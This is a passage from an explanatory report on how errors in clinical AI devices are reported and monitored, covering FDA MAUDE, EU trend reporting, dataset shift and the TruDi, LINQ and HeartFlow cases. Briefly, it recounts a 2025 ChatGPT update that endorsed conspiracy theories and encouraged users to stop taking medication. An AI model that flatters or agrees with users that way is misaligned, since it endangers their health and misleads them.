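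Summaries work best for familiar faults whose cases are much alike, such as a battery that runs down early. With an algorithm, the useful facts are usually in the individual case, such as the type of scan and what the software showed. More than half of the AI devices that Ren and colleagues studied were eligible for summary reporting of malfunctions. The FDA could withdraw that option for errors in an AI product's output, or require companies to attach the individual cases to the summary.

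### What the forms could ask

People who report device problems choose from a list of codes to describe what went wrong, and the list suits software poorly. In openFDA's counts for reports on all devices from June to October 2026, the most common code was for an incorrect, inadequate or imprecise result, used 250,506 times. That code doesn't show whether the fault lay in a sensor, a test strip or an algorithm. "Computer Software Problem" was used 10,231 times, less often than the code meaning that no appropriate code is available, which was used 13,293 times.

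The vocabulary that regulators share internationally has a similar gap. According to Ren and colleagues, it sorts device problems into 27 main categories, one of which covers all software, including AI. A program that crashes and a model that fails on one group of patients could both fall into that category.

Ong and colleagues want regulators to add terms for AI to these vocabularies and to use standard identifiers that link the versions of a product. Calls for better identifiers are older than the concern about AI. Madris Tomes, a former FDA analyst, urged the agency to require a unique device identifier on every report and to stop removing the identifier from the public copy, according to RAPS. Tomes also wanted doctors to report faulty devices directly to the FDA instead of through the manufacturer.

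An identifier shows which product was involved but gives little information about the error. To capture the error, the form would also need fields for the software version, the input, the output and the user's response. The entries below, for a nodule that the lung software missed, are invented.

| What the form could ask | Possible answer | What several similar answers might reveal |
|---|---|---|
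| Software version | Version 4.2, installed nine days earlier | Errors that began with an update |
| Input | Low-dose scan from an older scanner | Poor performance on one type of scan |
| Output | No nodule marked, score just below the alert level | An alert level that is too high |
| User's response | Radiologist saw no mark and passed the scan | Too much trust in the software |

Today's reports most often leave the last question to guesswork. Babic and colleagues read the written accounts and found that many reports coded as malfunctions actually described a mistake by a technician or analyst. MAUDE has no way to count those mistakes or to show how the software's design contributed to them. Their example is a program that gives a patient's risk of diabetes as log odds, which most people can't easily convert to a percentage. Doctors could repeatedly misread the results even if the algorithm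 worked perfectly.

Adding a question doesn't guarantee an answer, though, as MAUDE's empty location fields show. The FDA may know a little more than the public, because the law requires it to delete the identities of reporters and facilities before it publishes the data. But a longer form would not have helped Dario's staff with the users who never replied. Software, however, can save its own version number, input and output and attach them to a report automatically, so the user would have to supply only the last answer in the table.

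### Reporting to someone other than the manufacturer

Manufacturers file more than 95% of the reports in MAUDE, according to Schneider. Hospitals can also report errors to patient safety organisations, which Congress created in a 2005 law. The law keeps these reports confidential and makes them difficult to use in a lawsuit. This is the closest thing American medicine has to aviation's protection for people who report near misses.

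In October 2023 President Biden ordered the health department to work with these organisations on a common way to identify clinical errors caused by AI, and to plan a central collection of incidents. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That September the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, published guidance encouraging hospitals to report AI safety events confidentially, including through patient safety organisations.

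The organisations could pool cases from many hospitals and notice when the same product keeps coming up. Unlike MAUDE, they can accept near misses that hospitals have no duty to report. But confidentiality also limits what other hospitals, researchers and the public can learn. A hospital must still report deaths and serious injuries by law, so it may have to describe one event to two organisations.

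ECRI, a non-profit organisation that studies the safety of medical technology, has extended its network for reporting device problems to cover AI. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced the change in November 2026 and said that reports had begun to arrive, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026). The article doesn't give their number or describe their contents, so it is too early to know whether the network finds problems that MAUDE misses. ECRI also has an FDA contract to help develop a way of measuring how AI devices perform in use, so it evidently doesn't expect reports to be enough.

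### Quarterly updates and trend reports

Some proposals go beyond improving the reporting forms. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every quarter about significant updates to the training data and substantial changes in where and how people use the product. If a company developed a triage tool for general wards and a hospital began to use it in intensive care, the company would include that change in its next quarterly report, even if the tool had not yet made a mistake there. This depends on the company knowing about the change, and Babic and colleagues accept that the patients a tool is used on can change without the company noticing.

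They would also require quarterly performance updates, for which the company would look for patients who are alike in every medically relevant way but get very different results from the algorithm. One of their examples is a skin cancer program that relies on the contrast between a mole and the skin around it, and so wrongly flags harmless moles more often in paler patients. Detecting this problem requires comparing at least two patients, so a report on one of them could not reveal it. The update could also compare performance across racial or economic groups.

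European law already requires a similar report. Under Article 88 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects if the increase could make the device's risks unacceptable compared with its benefits. The manufacturer specifies in advance the expected frequency of these incidents, the observation period and the statistical method. Incidents that would not be worth reporting individually can therefore count towards a trend that must be reported.

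This would make it easier to judge whether a missed nodule is a malfunction. Suppose the lung software has a stated sensitivity of 90%. If it reads scans from 1,000 patients with cancer, the manufacturer should expect about 100 misses, and 130 would be very unlikely to happen by chance. A hospital with 20 such patients should expect two misses, but it would see four or more by chance about 13% of the time.

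The EU's separate regulation for laboratory tests applies the idea directly to wrong results. A manufacturer doesn't have to report expected errors individually if it has documented how often they happen, but it must report a significant increase compared with the test's stated performance. That regulation covers software that analyses samples such as blood or tissue, so the lung software would fall under Article 88 instead.

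The quarterly performance updates and the trend reports depend on measurement rather than on reports of single events. To compare 130 misses with an expected 100, someone has to know that there were 1,000 patients with cancer, including those the software missed, which means following patients and checking later diagnoses. A company could try to apply Article 88 with less work by dividing the complaints it receives by the number of scans, but that rate would still miss any increase in errors that nobody noticed.

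Access to these reports is another problem. When Ong and colleagues surveyed regulators' databases in May 2025, the EU's shared device database did not yet have a section for adverse events, and each member country kept its own records. A trend that would be clear in the combined records may be hard to see in one country's.

### Whether people would report more

All the proposals that rely on individual reports need people to send them, and clinicians do seem to notice problems that they don't report. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey on materiovigilance among healthcare professionals* (2026), which combines surveys about the reporting of device problems, found that about 45% of health professionals had come across an adverse event involving a device, while 17% had ever reported one. The two figures come from different sets of surveys, whose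 results varied widely, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to how much goes unreported.

The best evidence on how to increase reporting comes from research on medicines. *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024) is a review of 15 studies for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. The studies had about 62,000 participants, and all took place in large hospitals in high-income countries.

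The most promising approach gave staff an education session about adverse drug reactions, a reminder card and a report form. In five studies with 21,655 participants, this tripled the number of reports compared with usual practice (risk ratio 3.00, 95% confidence interval 1.53 to 5.90). Reports of serious reactions also roughly tripled. Reports of unexpected reactions rose 4.7-fold and those involving new drugs 8.7-fold, although fewer studies measured these and the estimates are very imprecise. These increases are encouraging for AI because the FDA most needs to hear about unfamiliar problems with new products.

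In one study, adding questions about drug reactions to a hospital discharge form roughly doubled the number of reports (risk ratio 2.06, interval 1.11 to 3.83). Shalviri and colleagues rate this evidence as low-certainty, so the true effect could be substantially different. They could not tell whether several other ideas work, including financial incentives and a link to the reporting form in patients' electronic records. A "report this result" button in an AI product would be similar to that link, so its effect is also uncertain.

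None of the 15 studies counted false reports. A campaign that triples the number of reports might bring in three times as many real problems, or a lot of mistaken suspicions that analysts have to sort through. False reports could be a particular problem with AI, because a clinician who disagrees with the software may be the one who is wrong.

Even if the tripling applied fully to AI, it would change only the last step of the reporting chain. In the earlier example, people traced 50 errors to the lung software and reported five of them. Tripling the share reported would raise the number of reports to 15. For reports to exceed 50, the training would also have to help clinicians notice more of the errors or connect more of them to the software.

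## The case that single reports cannot show an algorithm's errors

Babic and colleagues argue that many problems with clinical AI, perhaps most, leave no event to describe because they exist only across a group of patients. Tripling the number of reports would not reveal these problems.

### A probability that is wrong on average

Many clinical tools give a probability instead of a yes or no. Suppose a tool gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and later tests show that the patient is healthy. The doctor can't call this a malfunction, because one in five patients with that score should be healthy if the tool is accurate.

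Babic and colleagues extend the example to 100 patients. The tool gives each an 80% chance of having the disease, and 30 have it. If the tool were accurate, about 80 would have it, and chance would rarely move that number by more than eight in either direction. The tool is therefore very poorly calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities don't match how often the disease occurs. It also gives sick and healthy patients the same score, so it can't help a doctor tell them apart.

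The individual records look normal. The tool seems to have been right about the 30 sick patients. The other 70 had a worrying score, followed by a test that found no disease. Some may have had a biopsy they didn't need, but a doctor who reported one of these cases would be describing something that also happens with a perfectly calibrated tool.

A clinic that kept a tally could expose a tool this bad quickly, with fewer than 100 patients. If the tool were well calibrated, the chance that three or fewer of ten such patients have the disease would be below one in 1,000. But the reporting rules don't require clinics to keep a tally. Smaller errors are harder to find. If a tool predicted 35% and the true figure was 30%, a clinic would need several hundred patients to be reasonably sure of the error.

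### Extra missed cancers

The same difficulty arises when software gives a plain yes or no. Suppose it screens 10,000 people, of whom 50 have cancer. That rate of 5 per 1,000 is slightly below the detection rates in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study in which radiologists found 5.7 breast cancers per 1,000 women without AI and 6.7 with it.

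At a sensitivity of 90%, the software finds 45 of the 50 cancers and misses five. If its sensitivity falls to 85%, it misses an average of 7.5 cancers per group of 10,000 people.

An investigator could study the scan and the tumour in detail and still not know whether the fall in sensitivity caused any particular one of those misses. In every case, a person had cancer and the software passed the scan as clear. Five of every 7.5 misses would have happened anyway, so with no other information, there is a one in three chance that any given miss was due to the fall.

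Even the total number of misses may not be enough to distinguish 90% sensitivity from 85%. Software with 90% sensitivity would miss eight or more of the 50 cancers about 12% of the time, and software with 85% sensitivity would miss five or fewer about 22% of the time. The number of reports is even less informative. If people reported one miss in ten, a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 85% would raise the expected number of reports from 0.5 to 0.75.

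The one exception is when a software update caused the fall and the hospital kept the scans. The company could then run the old version on those scans and list the cancers that only the old version finds. It would also have to list those that only the new version finds, since an update can help some patients and harm others. But if the patients or the scanners changed instead of the software, the company has no better version to run.

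Screening also misses cancers too often for a single miss to look suspicious. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's software on 115,973 mammograms from the UK's National Health Service and followed the women for 39 months. The software flagged 54% of the women who turned out to have cancer during that time, and the first human reader flagged 44%. The software flagged 91% of the cancers that doctors had found at the original screening. Some of the later cancers may not have been visible at that screening, but it is ordinary for a cancer to appear two years after a clear result, with or without AI.

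### When the patients or the disease change

An algorithm can become less accurate even if nobody alters it, because the patients or conditions it is used with now may differ from those it was built on. This difference is called dataset shift.

In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes but the relationship between signs and disease stays the same. Suppose the lung software finds 95% of large cancers and 70% of small ones. If 80% of the cancers are large, its overall sensitivity is 90%. If the hospital starts scanning people earlier and only half of the cancers are large, overall sensitivity drops to 82.5%. The software still finds tumours of each size at the same rate, so no single miss differs in kind from earlier ones.

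In concept drift, the link between the signs and the disease changes. Suppose spots with a certain appearance are cancer in 30% of the patients who have them. An infection that leaves similar spots then spreads through the area, and the figure falls to 10%. The software still gives these patients a 30% risk, and each scan looks like the ones it handled correctly before.

A hospital can detect covariate shift by comparing its current patients with earlier ones, before anyone knows who has cancer. It needs ground truth, such as biopsy results, to detect concept drift. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. Babic and colleagues suggest that a tool moved from New York to California could suffer concept drift, because the most common chronic conditions differ between the states. That difference is closer to covariate shift, unless the same signs also predict different outcomes in the two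 states.

In 2023, Kelly and colleagues ran Google's software at 12 London screening sites without letting it affect anyone's care. They had used data from 2016 to set the score at which the software would recall a woman for more tests. At one screening service, the software would have recalled 11.3% of women, compared with 3.8% for the first human reader. At the other, it would have recalled 12.3%, compared with 5.3%. The team noticed after about two weeks and raised the thresholds, and the software's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The software still ranked women by risk about as well as before, but its scores had shifted, so the old threshold no longer suited them.

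A single unnecessary recall would not have revealed this. Screening found cancer in fewer than 1% of the women in the London study, so most women recalled by any reader, human or machine, did not have it. Even the recall rate was hard to interpret, because it varied widely from week to week.

Equipment may have contributed. In the team's earlier data, the software recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model of mammography machine and 6.3% of those scanned on an older model from the same manufacturer. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) found large differences in one commercial algorithm's performance on images from three devices in Switzerland. In the UK, *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 machines and found that image-processing settings and software versions differed between sites and over time.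 The audit did not measure whether those differences affected AI, but it suggests that a routine scanner upgrade could change an algorithm's accuracy without anyone linking the change to the upgrade.

### Unequal errors and unstable results

An acceptable overall error rate can hide a poor one for a smaller group. Suppose one group makes up a fifth of the people screened and has ten of the 50 cancers. The software's sensitivity is 82% in that group and 92% in everyone else, so it is 90% overall. The smaller group would have 36% of the misses with only a fifth of the cancers, but each miss would look like any other.

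A large set of reports might still reveal the pattern. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose comparing a group's share of the reports with its share of the people who use a system. If the first is at least β times the second, and the group's ratio of reports to harms is at most *b* times the average, then:

the group's risk of harm ÷ the average risk ≥ β ÷ *b*

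In the screening example, the smaller group would have 36% of the reports if everyone reported equally readily, so β would be 36 ÷ 20, or 1.8. If the group might be up to 1.25 times as ready to report as the average, its risk would still be at least 1.44 times the average. But if it might be 1.8 times as ready, the reports would be no evidence of extra risk.

The team tested the method on vaccine reports and mortgage decisions, and it identified groups already known to suffer more harm. This is an important exception to the argument that reports can't reveal when one group is harmed more than others. But analysts would need a breakdown of everyone who used the product, and even the total number of users is usually unknown. People in each group would also have to notice the harm at similar rates. With only five misses in 10,000 scans, analysts would have to combine reports from many hospitals.

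Direct measurement is also imprecise for small groups. Kelly and colleagues found no systematic differences between groups, but some groups had few cancers. Among 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, the software's sensitivity was 4.8 percentage points lower than the first reader's, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 points lower to no difference.

An unstable program, like the skin cancer program described earlier, gives very different results for patients who are medically alike. Computer scientists define a stable program as one where the difference between two outputs is never more than a fixed multiple of the difference between the two inputs. Checking this requires a comparison, but one doctor could sometimes make it alone. If a patient has two scans within minutes and the software flags only one, the doctor has a pair of nearly identical inputs and a specific event to report.

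### Tools that clinicians ignore

A tool can also fail because nobody uses it, as the triage tool did in the earlier hypothetical case. Babic and colleagues compare such unseen failures to offences that are missing from crime statistics because nobody was arrested.

Ignoring a useless tool may not harm patients directly, since they get the care they would have had without it. The risk is greater if the hospital has cut staff because it expects the tool to work, or if doctors get used to dismissing warnings. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes how pop-up warnings in patient records can contribute to alert fatigue and how faulty warnings lead clinicians to override them.

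Unlike a fall in sensitivity, this problem is visible to a single user, who could report that the tool is no help and that colleagues ignore it. If nobody reports it, usage records could reveal it. In the German study, radiologists chose whether to use the AI, and they used it for 260,739 of 463,094 women, or 56%. That figure doesn't explain why they didn't use it for the rest, but a hospital that saw its own rate fall from 56% to 5% would know to look for the reason.

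### Errors that one person can recognise

Many algorithmic errors are visible in a single case. The Reuters article *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes a report that Sonio Detect, software for prenatal ultrasound, was mislabeling parts of the fetus. Someone trained to read ultrasound can see that error without statistics. Samsung Medison, which owns the software, said the report did not indicate a safety issue.

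The wrong microbe names from bioMérieux's laboratory machine are errors of the same kind. According to Babic and colleagues, many of them seem to come from gaps in the machine's reference library of known microbes, a fault the company can look for after one good report.

Advice from language models can be just as easy to check. In *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) propose that hospitals review AI errors case by case, as surgeons review deaths and complications. In one of their illustrative cases, an AI tool accepts a pill bottle's instruction to take methotrexate daily, when the patient should take it weekly. A pharmacist would recognise the danger immediately. Mui and colleagues also argue that monitoring overall performance can detect a change but rarely explains why a particular case went wrong.

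Several reports of the same problem can prompt someone to investigate the whole system. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users complained online that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. The company withdrew the update about a week later. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) use this episode to argue for formal systems that collect reports about AI and look for patterns in them. They point out that the problem was unusually easy to spot because it seemed to affect everyone and made for entertaining posts. A fault that affected a small group of patients might never attract such attention.

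An error that one person could recognise can also go unnoticed for years. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) examined automatic reminders that followed fixed rules, not AI, at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One prompted doctors to check the thyroid function of patients who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for a year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed, and the reminder stopped appearing for patients who started the drug after that. Nobody noticed until February 2013, when the reminder failed to appear while one of the researchers was demonstrating the system.

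The team then plotted how often each of the hospital's 201 reminders appeared and found another failure, a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead that had been faulty for 850 days. By contrast, when an upgrade caused many wrong reminders, including one to order a mammogram for a two-month-old boy, users reported it at once. People notice unwanted output much more readily than missing output, so reports expose false alarms better than misses.

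### Whether the rules are the obstacle

The FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016) suggests that a gradual decline in a device's performance can be a reportable event. *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing medical AI after it goes on sale, says that it is not one and that the FDA's database therefore can't capture it. Under the FDA's guidance, which is not binding, a device malfunctions if it fails to meet its performance specifications, which include every claim in the labelling. If a company claims a sensitivity of 90% and learns that the true figure is 85%, the product appears to have malfunctioned. The decline would be reportable if it was likely to cause death or serious injury. The company could learn of it from a scientific article or its own analysis, both of which the guidance lists as sources of complaints.

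The guidance also weakens a manufacturer's defence that its software is expected to miss one cancer in ten. That may be a reason not to call a miss a malfunction, but the FDA says anticipated events are not exempt if the device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, including indirect harm from a failed diagnostic device. All 7.5 misses in the screening example could therefore be reportable if they led to serious injury, but no report on a single patient could show that there should have been only five.

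Some failures go unreported even though one person could describe the problem. Others can't be reported from a single case, because the evidence doesn't exist until someone compares patients or calculates a rate.

| Failure | Could a report on one case show it? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled organ, wrong microbe or dangerous drug advice | Yes | A person who checks the output |
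| Missing reminder | Yes, if someone expects it | A test patient, or a count of reminders over time |
| Tool that clinicians ignore | Yes, as a complaint from a user | Records of how often people use it |
| Unstable results | Only if the case includes a close comparison | Repeat scans or closely matched patients |
| Poor calibration | No | Predictions compared with outcomes |
| Fall in sensitivity | No | Follow-up that finds the missed cancers |
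| Change in the mix of patients | No | Current patients compared with earlier ones |
| Change in the link between signs and disease | No | Later diagnoses |
| Unequal error rates | No, though many reports together might | Error rates for each group |

Better reporting could catch many of the failures in the first three rows. To find most of the others, a company or hospital would have to measure performance, as the proposals for quarterly updates and trend reports would require.

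It is unclear how many of AI's errors are ones that no single case can show. Babic and colleagues support their estimate of "perhaps most" mainly with hypothetical examples. Their 943 reports can't settle the question, because errors of this kind would not be among them.

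## The case that reports prove little against a device

Manufacturers have a reasonable objection to using these reports as evidence against a product. A report shows that a device was in use when something went wrong, but not that the device caused the problem, let alone that its algorithm did.

Some patients have complications with or without the device. Suppose one in 10,000 sinus operations leads to a serious complication, whatever equipment the surgeon uses. If surgeons use a navigation system in 50,000 operations, about five of those operations will lead to a serious complication even if the system works perfectly. If they use it mainly for difficult cases, the number will be higher. The law also requires companies to report on suspicion, before anyone knows the cause. If the public took every report as an admission of fault, companies would have a reason to report as little as possible.

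The TruDi Navigation System is a good test of this argument, because reports about it rose steeply after it gained AI.

### TruDi before and after AI

TruDi uses electromagnetic tracking to show ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Surgeons completed the first cases on 16 April 2018, according to Johnson & Johnson (2018), whose subsidiary Acclarent sold the system. In September 2021, Acclarent (2021) announced two AI functions, TruSeg and TruPath. TruSeg labels structures such as the eyes and brain on a CT scan taken before the operation, so the system can warn the surgeon when an instrument gets close to one. According to Acclarent (2022), TruPath plots the shortest valid path that doesn't cross bone.

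The Reuters investigation *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* found that the FDA had received eight reports about TruDi in about three years before the AI was added, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury, and at least 100 since then. Nobody has confirmed the reports. The later ones describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025, most of which allegedly happened after TruDi showed surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Cerebrospinal fluid, which surrounds the brain, reportedly leaked from one patient's nose. A surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

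Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only "that a TruDi system was in use" in an operation where an adverse event took place. The company said there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the alleged injuries and either TruDi or its AI.

The product's design partly supports the company's defense of the AI. According to Acclarent's descriptions, the tracking system locates the instrument, while the AI labels the anatomy and plans a route. An AI error would therefore be more likely to mislabel an artery than to show an instrument in the wrong place. Surgeons also don't seem to need the AI for every operation. The manual, Johnson & Johnson's *TruDi Navigation System IFU*, has separate instructions for loading an ordinary scan and one with TruSeg, so a report that names TruDi may describe an operation in which the AI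 was off.

TruDi has had other faults that could show an instrument in the wrong place. In September 2023 Acclarent issued a recall because one software release displayed the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong position. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) gives the cause as "Software Design Change" and does not mention AI. RegDataLab's *Z-2507-2024 Class II Ongoing* (2024) covers 265 suction instruments that had been wrongly calibrated. In October 2025 Integra recalled 1,198 adapters because some versions, when used with certain patient trackers, might make the system less accurate than specified, according to RegDataLab's *Z-0420-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025).

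These recalls weaken the company's defense of the device, though they help its case on the AI. The FDA lists cerebrospinal fluid leaks and skull base damage among the possible results of the 2023 fault, and the injury reports describe similar harm. This shows that TruDi could mislead a surgeon in the way the reports allege, though it doesn't prove that a recalled part hurt any of these patients.

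### What the lawsuits have settled

The two patients who had strokes, Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough, sued in Texas. Ralph had her operation in June 2022 and Fernihough in May 2023. Each alleges damage to a carotid artery, which carries blood to the brain, and says TruDi's AI contributed. Fernihough also alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Reuters could not verify the patients' claims.

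The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations. The cases are weaker evidence against TruDi than two strokes under different surgeons would be, because they may share more than the device, such as the surgeon's technique or way of choosing patients.

Before suing, Ralph tried to find out whether the surgeon had made a mistake, the doctor monitoring her nervous system had made one, or the device was defective, particularly its AI. She already had a sworn statement from the surgeon and testimony from the monitoring company. According to her lawyer, the surgeon's records showed that he did not know he was near the carotid artery, and the monitoring had seemed to work properly. A trial judge ordered Acclarent to testify and hand over documents, but the appeals court overturned that order in June 2024. Justice Walker (2024) wrote in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State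 of Texas* that Ralph had not shown why she needed this evidence before suing. The court did not consider whether TruDi was at fault.

Both suits were still under way in February 2026. That month a federal judge in Fort Worth urged the parties in a suit over AI-guided surgery to resolve a dispute about evidence themselves, according to *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (Mealey's, 2026). The suit is probably Fernihough's, because the court and the facts match. Neither case appears to have reached a verdict or a settlement since then, so the allegations about the AI remain untested.

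### What a ninefold rise could mean

Reports rose about ninefold, from about 2.7 a year (eight in three years) to 25 a year (100 in four years), or between tenfold and elevenfold counting from the exact launch dates. Chance probably doesn't explain the rise. Even allowing for the small number of early reports, the underlying rise would be roughly fivefold or more if each report describes a separate event, which may not be true.

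The reporting chain allows many explanations for a ninefold rise. The table shows four, with invented numbers.

| Operations per year | Failures per operation | Share of failures reported | Reports per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times as many | No change | No change | 9 times as many |
| 3 times as many | No change | 3 times as high | 9 times as many |
| 3 times as many | 3 times as many | No change | 9 times as many |
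| No change | 9 times as many | No change | 9 times as many |

TruDi is exactly as safe as before in the first two rows, but nine times as likely to fail in the last.

Use of TruDi probably grew. A new system starts with few customers, and TruDi's early years included 2020, when hospitals postponed many non-urgent operations. Willingness to report may have grown too. The 2023 recall notice included a request for hospitals to tell the company about any further problems with the curette, and a lawsuit can alert a company to an event it hadn't known about.

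The Reuters article can't have caused the rise, because it came out in February 2026, after the period it covers, but it could affect later numbers. The law firm Morgan & Morgan now invites patients who suffered unexpected harm after a TruDi procedure to get in touch (*TruDi Navigation System Lawsuits*). If reports rise in 2026, it will be hard to separate the effect of publicity from that of a change in the device.

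One in eight reports involved an injury before the AI, and about one in ten did afterwards. If hospitals had simply started to report more trivial faults, that share should have fallen sharply. The small change fits better with more use or more failures, but this is weak evidence because the earlier period had only one injury.

### Reports that blame the wrong thing

Some reports about other AI devices look different after someone investigates them. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's LINQ heart monitors, which sit under the skin and use AI, had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and found that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It blamed some of the others on data display problems, and had told the FDA that "user confusion" caused some. None of the reports mentioned an injury.

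If Medtronic is right, only one of the 16 reports involved a real miss. But the company was judging its own product, and it declined to explain fully what had happened in each case. A display problem can matter as much to a patient as an AI error if it keeps a doctor from seeing an abnormal rhythm. Medtronic also states in its product literature that the AI can misclassify real abnormal rhythms. The review covered only reported cases.

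In the HeartFlow false negative, doctors urgently referred the patient for cardiac catheterisation, in which they pass a thin tube into the heart. After an investigation, the company concluded that its analyst was at fault, not the software. Babic and colleagues therefore consider "Injury" the wrong label for the report. That is debatable, because the reporting rules cover human error as well as faulty software, and the patient received a wrong result from the product either way. But counting the case as an algorithm's error would be a mistake.

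Two deaths are recorded against Dario's glucose monitor, but neither written account linked the death to the device. Babic and colleagues describe one as a phone call from a woman whose husband had died, and the other as a report on a user with many health complications. A headline about two deaths linked to AI devices would have matched the database but misrepresented both reports.

The report on Sonio Detect, the prenatal ultrasound software, is different because whoever filed it blamed the "ai algorithm" directly. The software's AI labels fetal structures, so a wrong label is much easier to trace to the algorithm than a stroke during surgery. An expert could check the claim by comparing the label with the image, but would also need to know which version of the software produced the label. Reuters dates the report to June 2025 in one place and June 2022 in another, and software can change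 a great deal in three years.

### Why a low count can't clear a device

Manufacturers argue that a hundred reports can't show that a device is dangerous, because the count has no denominator. For the same reason, they can't cite a low count as proof that the device is safe.

For example, the WAVE Clinical Platform had two reports of emergency alerts that went astray. Neither incident led to a severe outcome, according to Babic and colleagues, but the same failure could kill someone if it happened again. Two failures would be an excellent record if the platform had sent a million emergency alerts, but an alarming one if it had sent 200. Other failures may also have gone unreported, since a nurse who never receives an alert may not know that there was one.

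The same problem affects one of the TruDi lawsuits, which alleges that the product was "arguably safer" before it had AI. Eight reports in three years can't establish that, because the older version may have misled surgeons just as often while fewer of them used it or reported problems.

### Tracing an event to the algorithm

Babic and colleagues point out that a patient can die while using a device without the device having caused the death, and that even a death caused by the device may have nothing to do with its AI. Investigators would need more than a report to tell which of these happened.

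To narrow down the cause of an injury involving TruDi, investigators would start with a log of the operation, with the CT scan, the labels TruSeg put on it, where the screen showed the instrument from moment to moment, and any warnings the system gave. They would also need a later scan or the surgeon's findings to show where the injury was.

| What the records show | Where to look for the cause |
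|---|---|
| TruSeg and TruPath were off | Something other than the AI |
| The screen showed the instrument in the wrong place | Tracking, calibration, or the match between the scan and the patient's head |
| The instrument's position was right, but the artery had a wrong label or none | TruSeg |
| The position and labels were right, but the planned route was unsafe | TruPath |
| The position, labels and route were right, and the system gave a warning | The surgeon's response, or a complication nobody could have prevented |

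More than one of these could be true in the same operation. Investigators could also run the saved scan through the software again, with and without TruSeg, to see whether the AI would have changed what the surgeon saw. The manual describes how to capture screenshots and video clips, so some hospitals may already have part of this record if someone saved them during the operation.

Version records would let investigators look for a pattern across operations. For the 2023 recall, the FDA names the two software builds affected, 2.3.1.144 and 2.3.1.166, and the two curette models that showed the error, and says version 2.3.2 was the fix. If reports of misplaced curettes stopped at hospitals that installed 2.3.2 and continued at those that hadn't, that would be good evidence that the software was responsible. Investigators can't make that comparison with reports that give only the name "TruDi".

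Usage figures would turn the counts into rates. Suppose surgeons used TruDi in 8,000 operations before it had AI and in 100,000 afterwards. The eight early reports and the 100 later ones would then both equal one report per 1,000 operations. If surgeons had used it in 25,000 operations afterwards, the rate would have risen to four per 1,000. The recall records count units, such as the 1,198 adapters, but one hospital might use an adapter every day and another once a month.

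Even with these rates, comparing TruDi before and after September 2021 would combine the effect of the AI with every other change since then. It would be better to compare operations that used the same software version, with and without TruSeg turned on. Surgeons might turn it on for harder cases, so investigators would have to compare patients with similar anatomy and disease.

The FDA can act on a dangerous device before establishing the AI's role, because the rules apply to the whole product, but it needs people who can investigate. Current and former staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 members of one FDA unit left in early 2025. The unit's scientists tried to break AI models and checked whether their performance got worse over time, according to the staff. The health department says it applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product and is still recruiting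 specialists.

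## How much reporting misses for drugs, and which harms

Nobody knows what share of clinical AI's errors is reported to the FDA, but researchers have measured the equivalent share for medicines many times. Their results also help show whether events go unreported at random or whether particular kinds are missed. If the gaps were random, the FDA would receive too few reports, but they would still give a fair picture of what goes wrong. If clinicians almost never report some kinds of harm, collecting more of the usual reports would still miss those harms.

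### How many reactions go unreported

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviews 37 studies from 12 countries. In each study, researchers searched intensively for adverse drug reactions in a group of patients, then checked how many had reached a local, regional or national reporting system. The median underreporting was 94%, so a typical system received reports of about six of every 100 reactions the researchers found.

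Some later papers mistake that median for a maximum. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, for example, describes underreporting "as high as 94%", but about half the studies found more than that. The middle half of the results ran from 82% to 98%, so it is risky to estimate the number of reactions by multiplying the number of reports. At 98% underreporting, 100 reports would represent 5,000 reactions, but at 82% only about 560.

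Underreporting was only a little lower for serious reactions. In five studies of general practice, the median was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, it was 95% for serious reactions. Another 19 studies each looked at one drug and one serious reaction it was known to cause, and their median was 85%.

Later estimates vary even more. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting in the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2017) divided the number of reports in the FDA's drug database by estimates of how many people used each drug, then compared the result with the rate of reactions expected from drug labels and published research. For statins, which lower cholesterol, the share reported ranged from about 0.01% to 44%, depending on the reaction. For some other drugs it was over 100%, so duplicate reports, reactions wrongly blamed on the drug or poor estimates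 of use must have inflated some of the figures.

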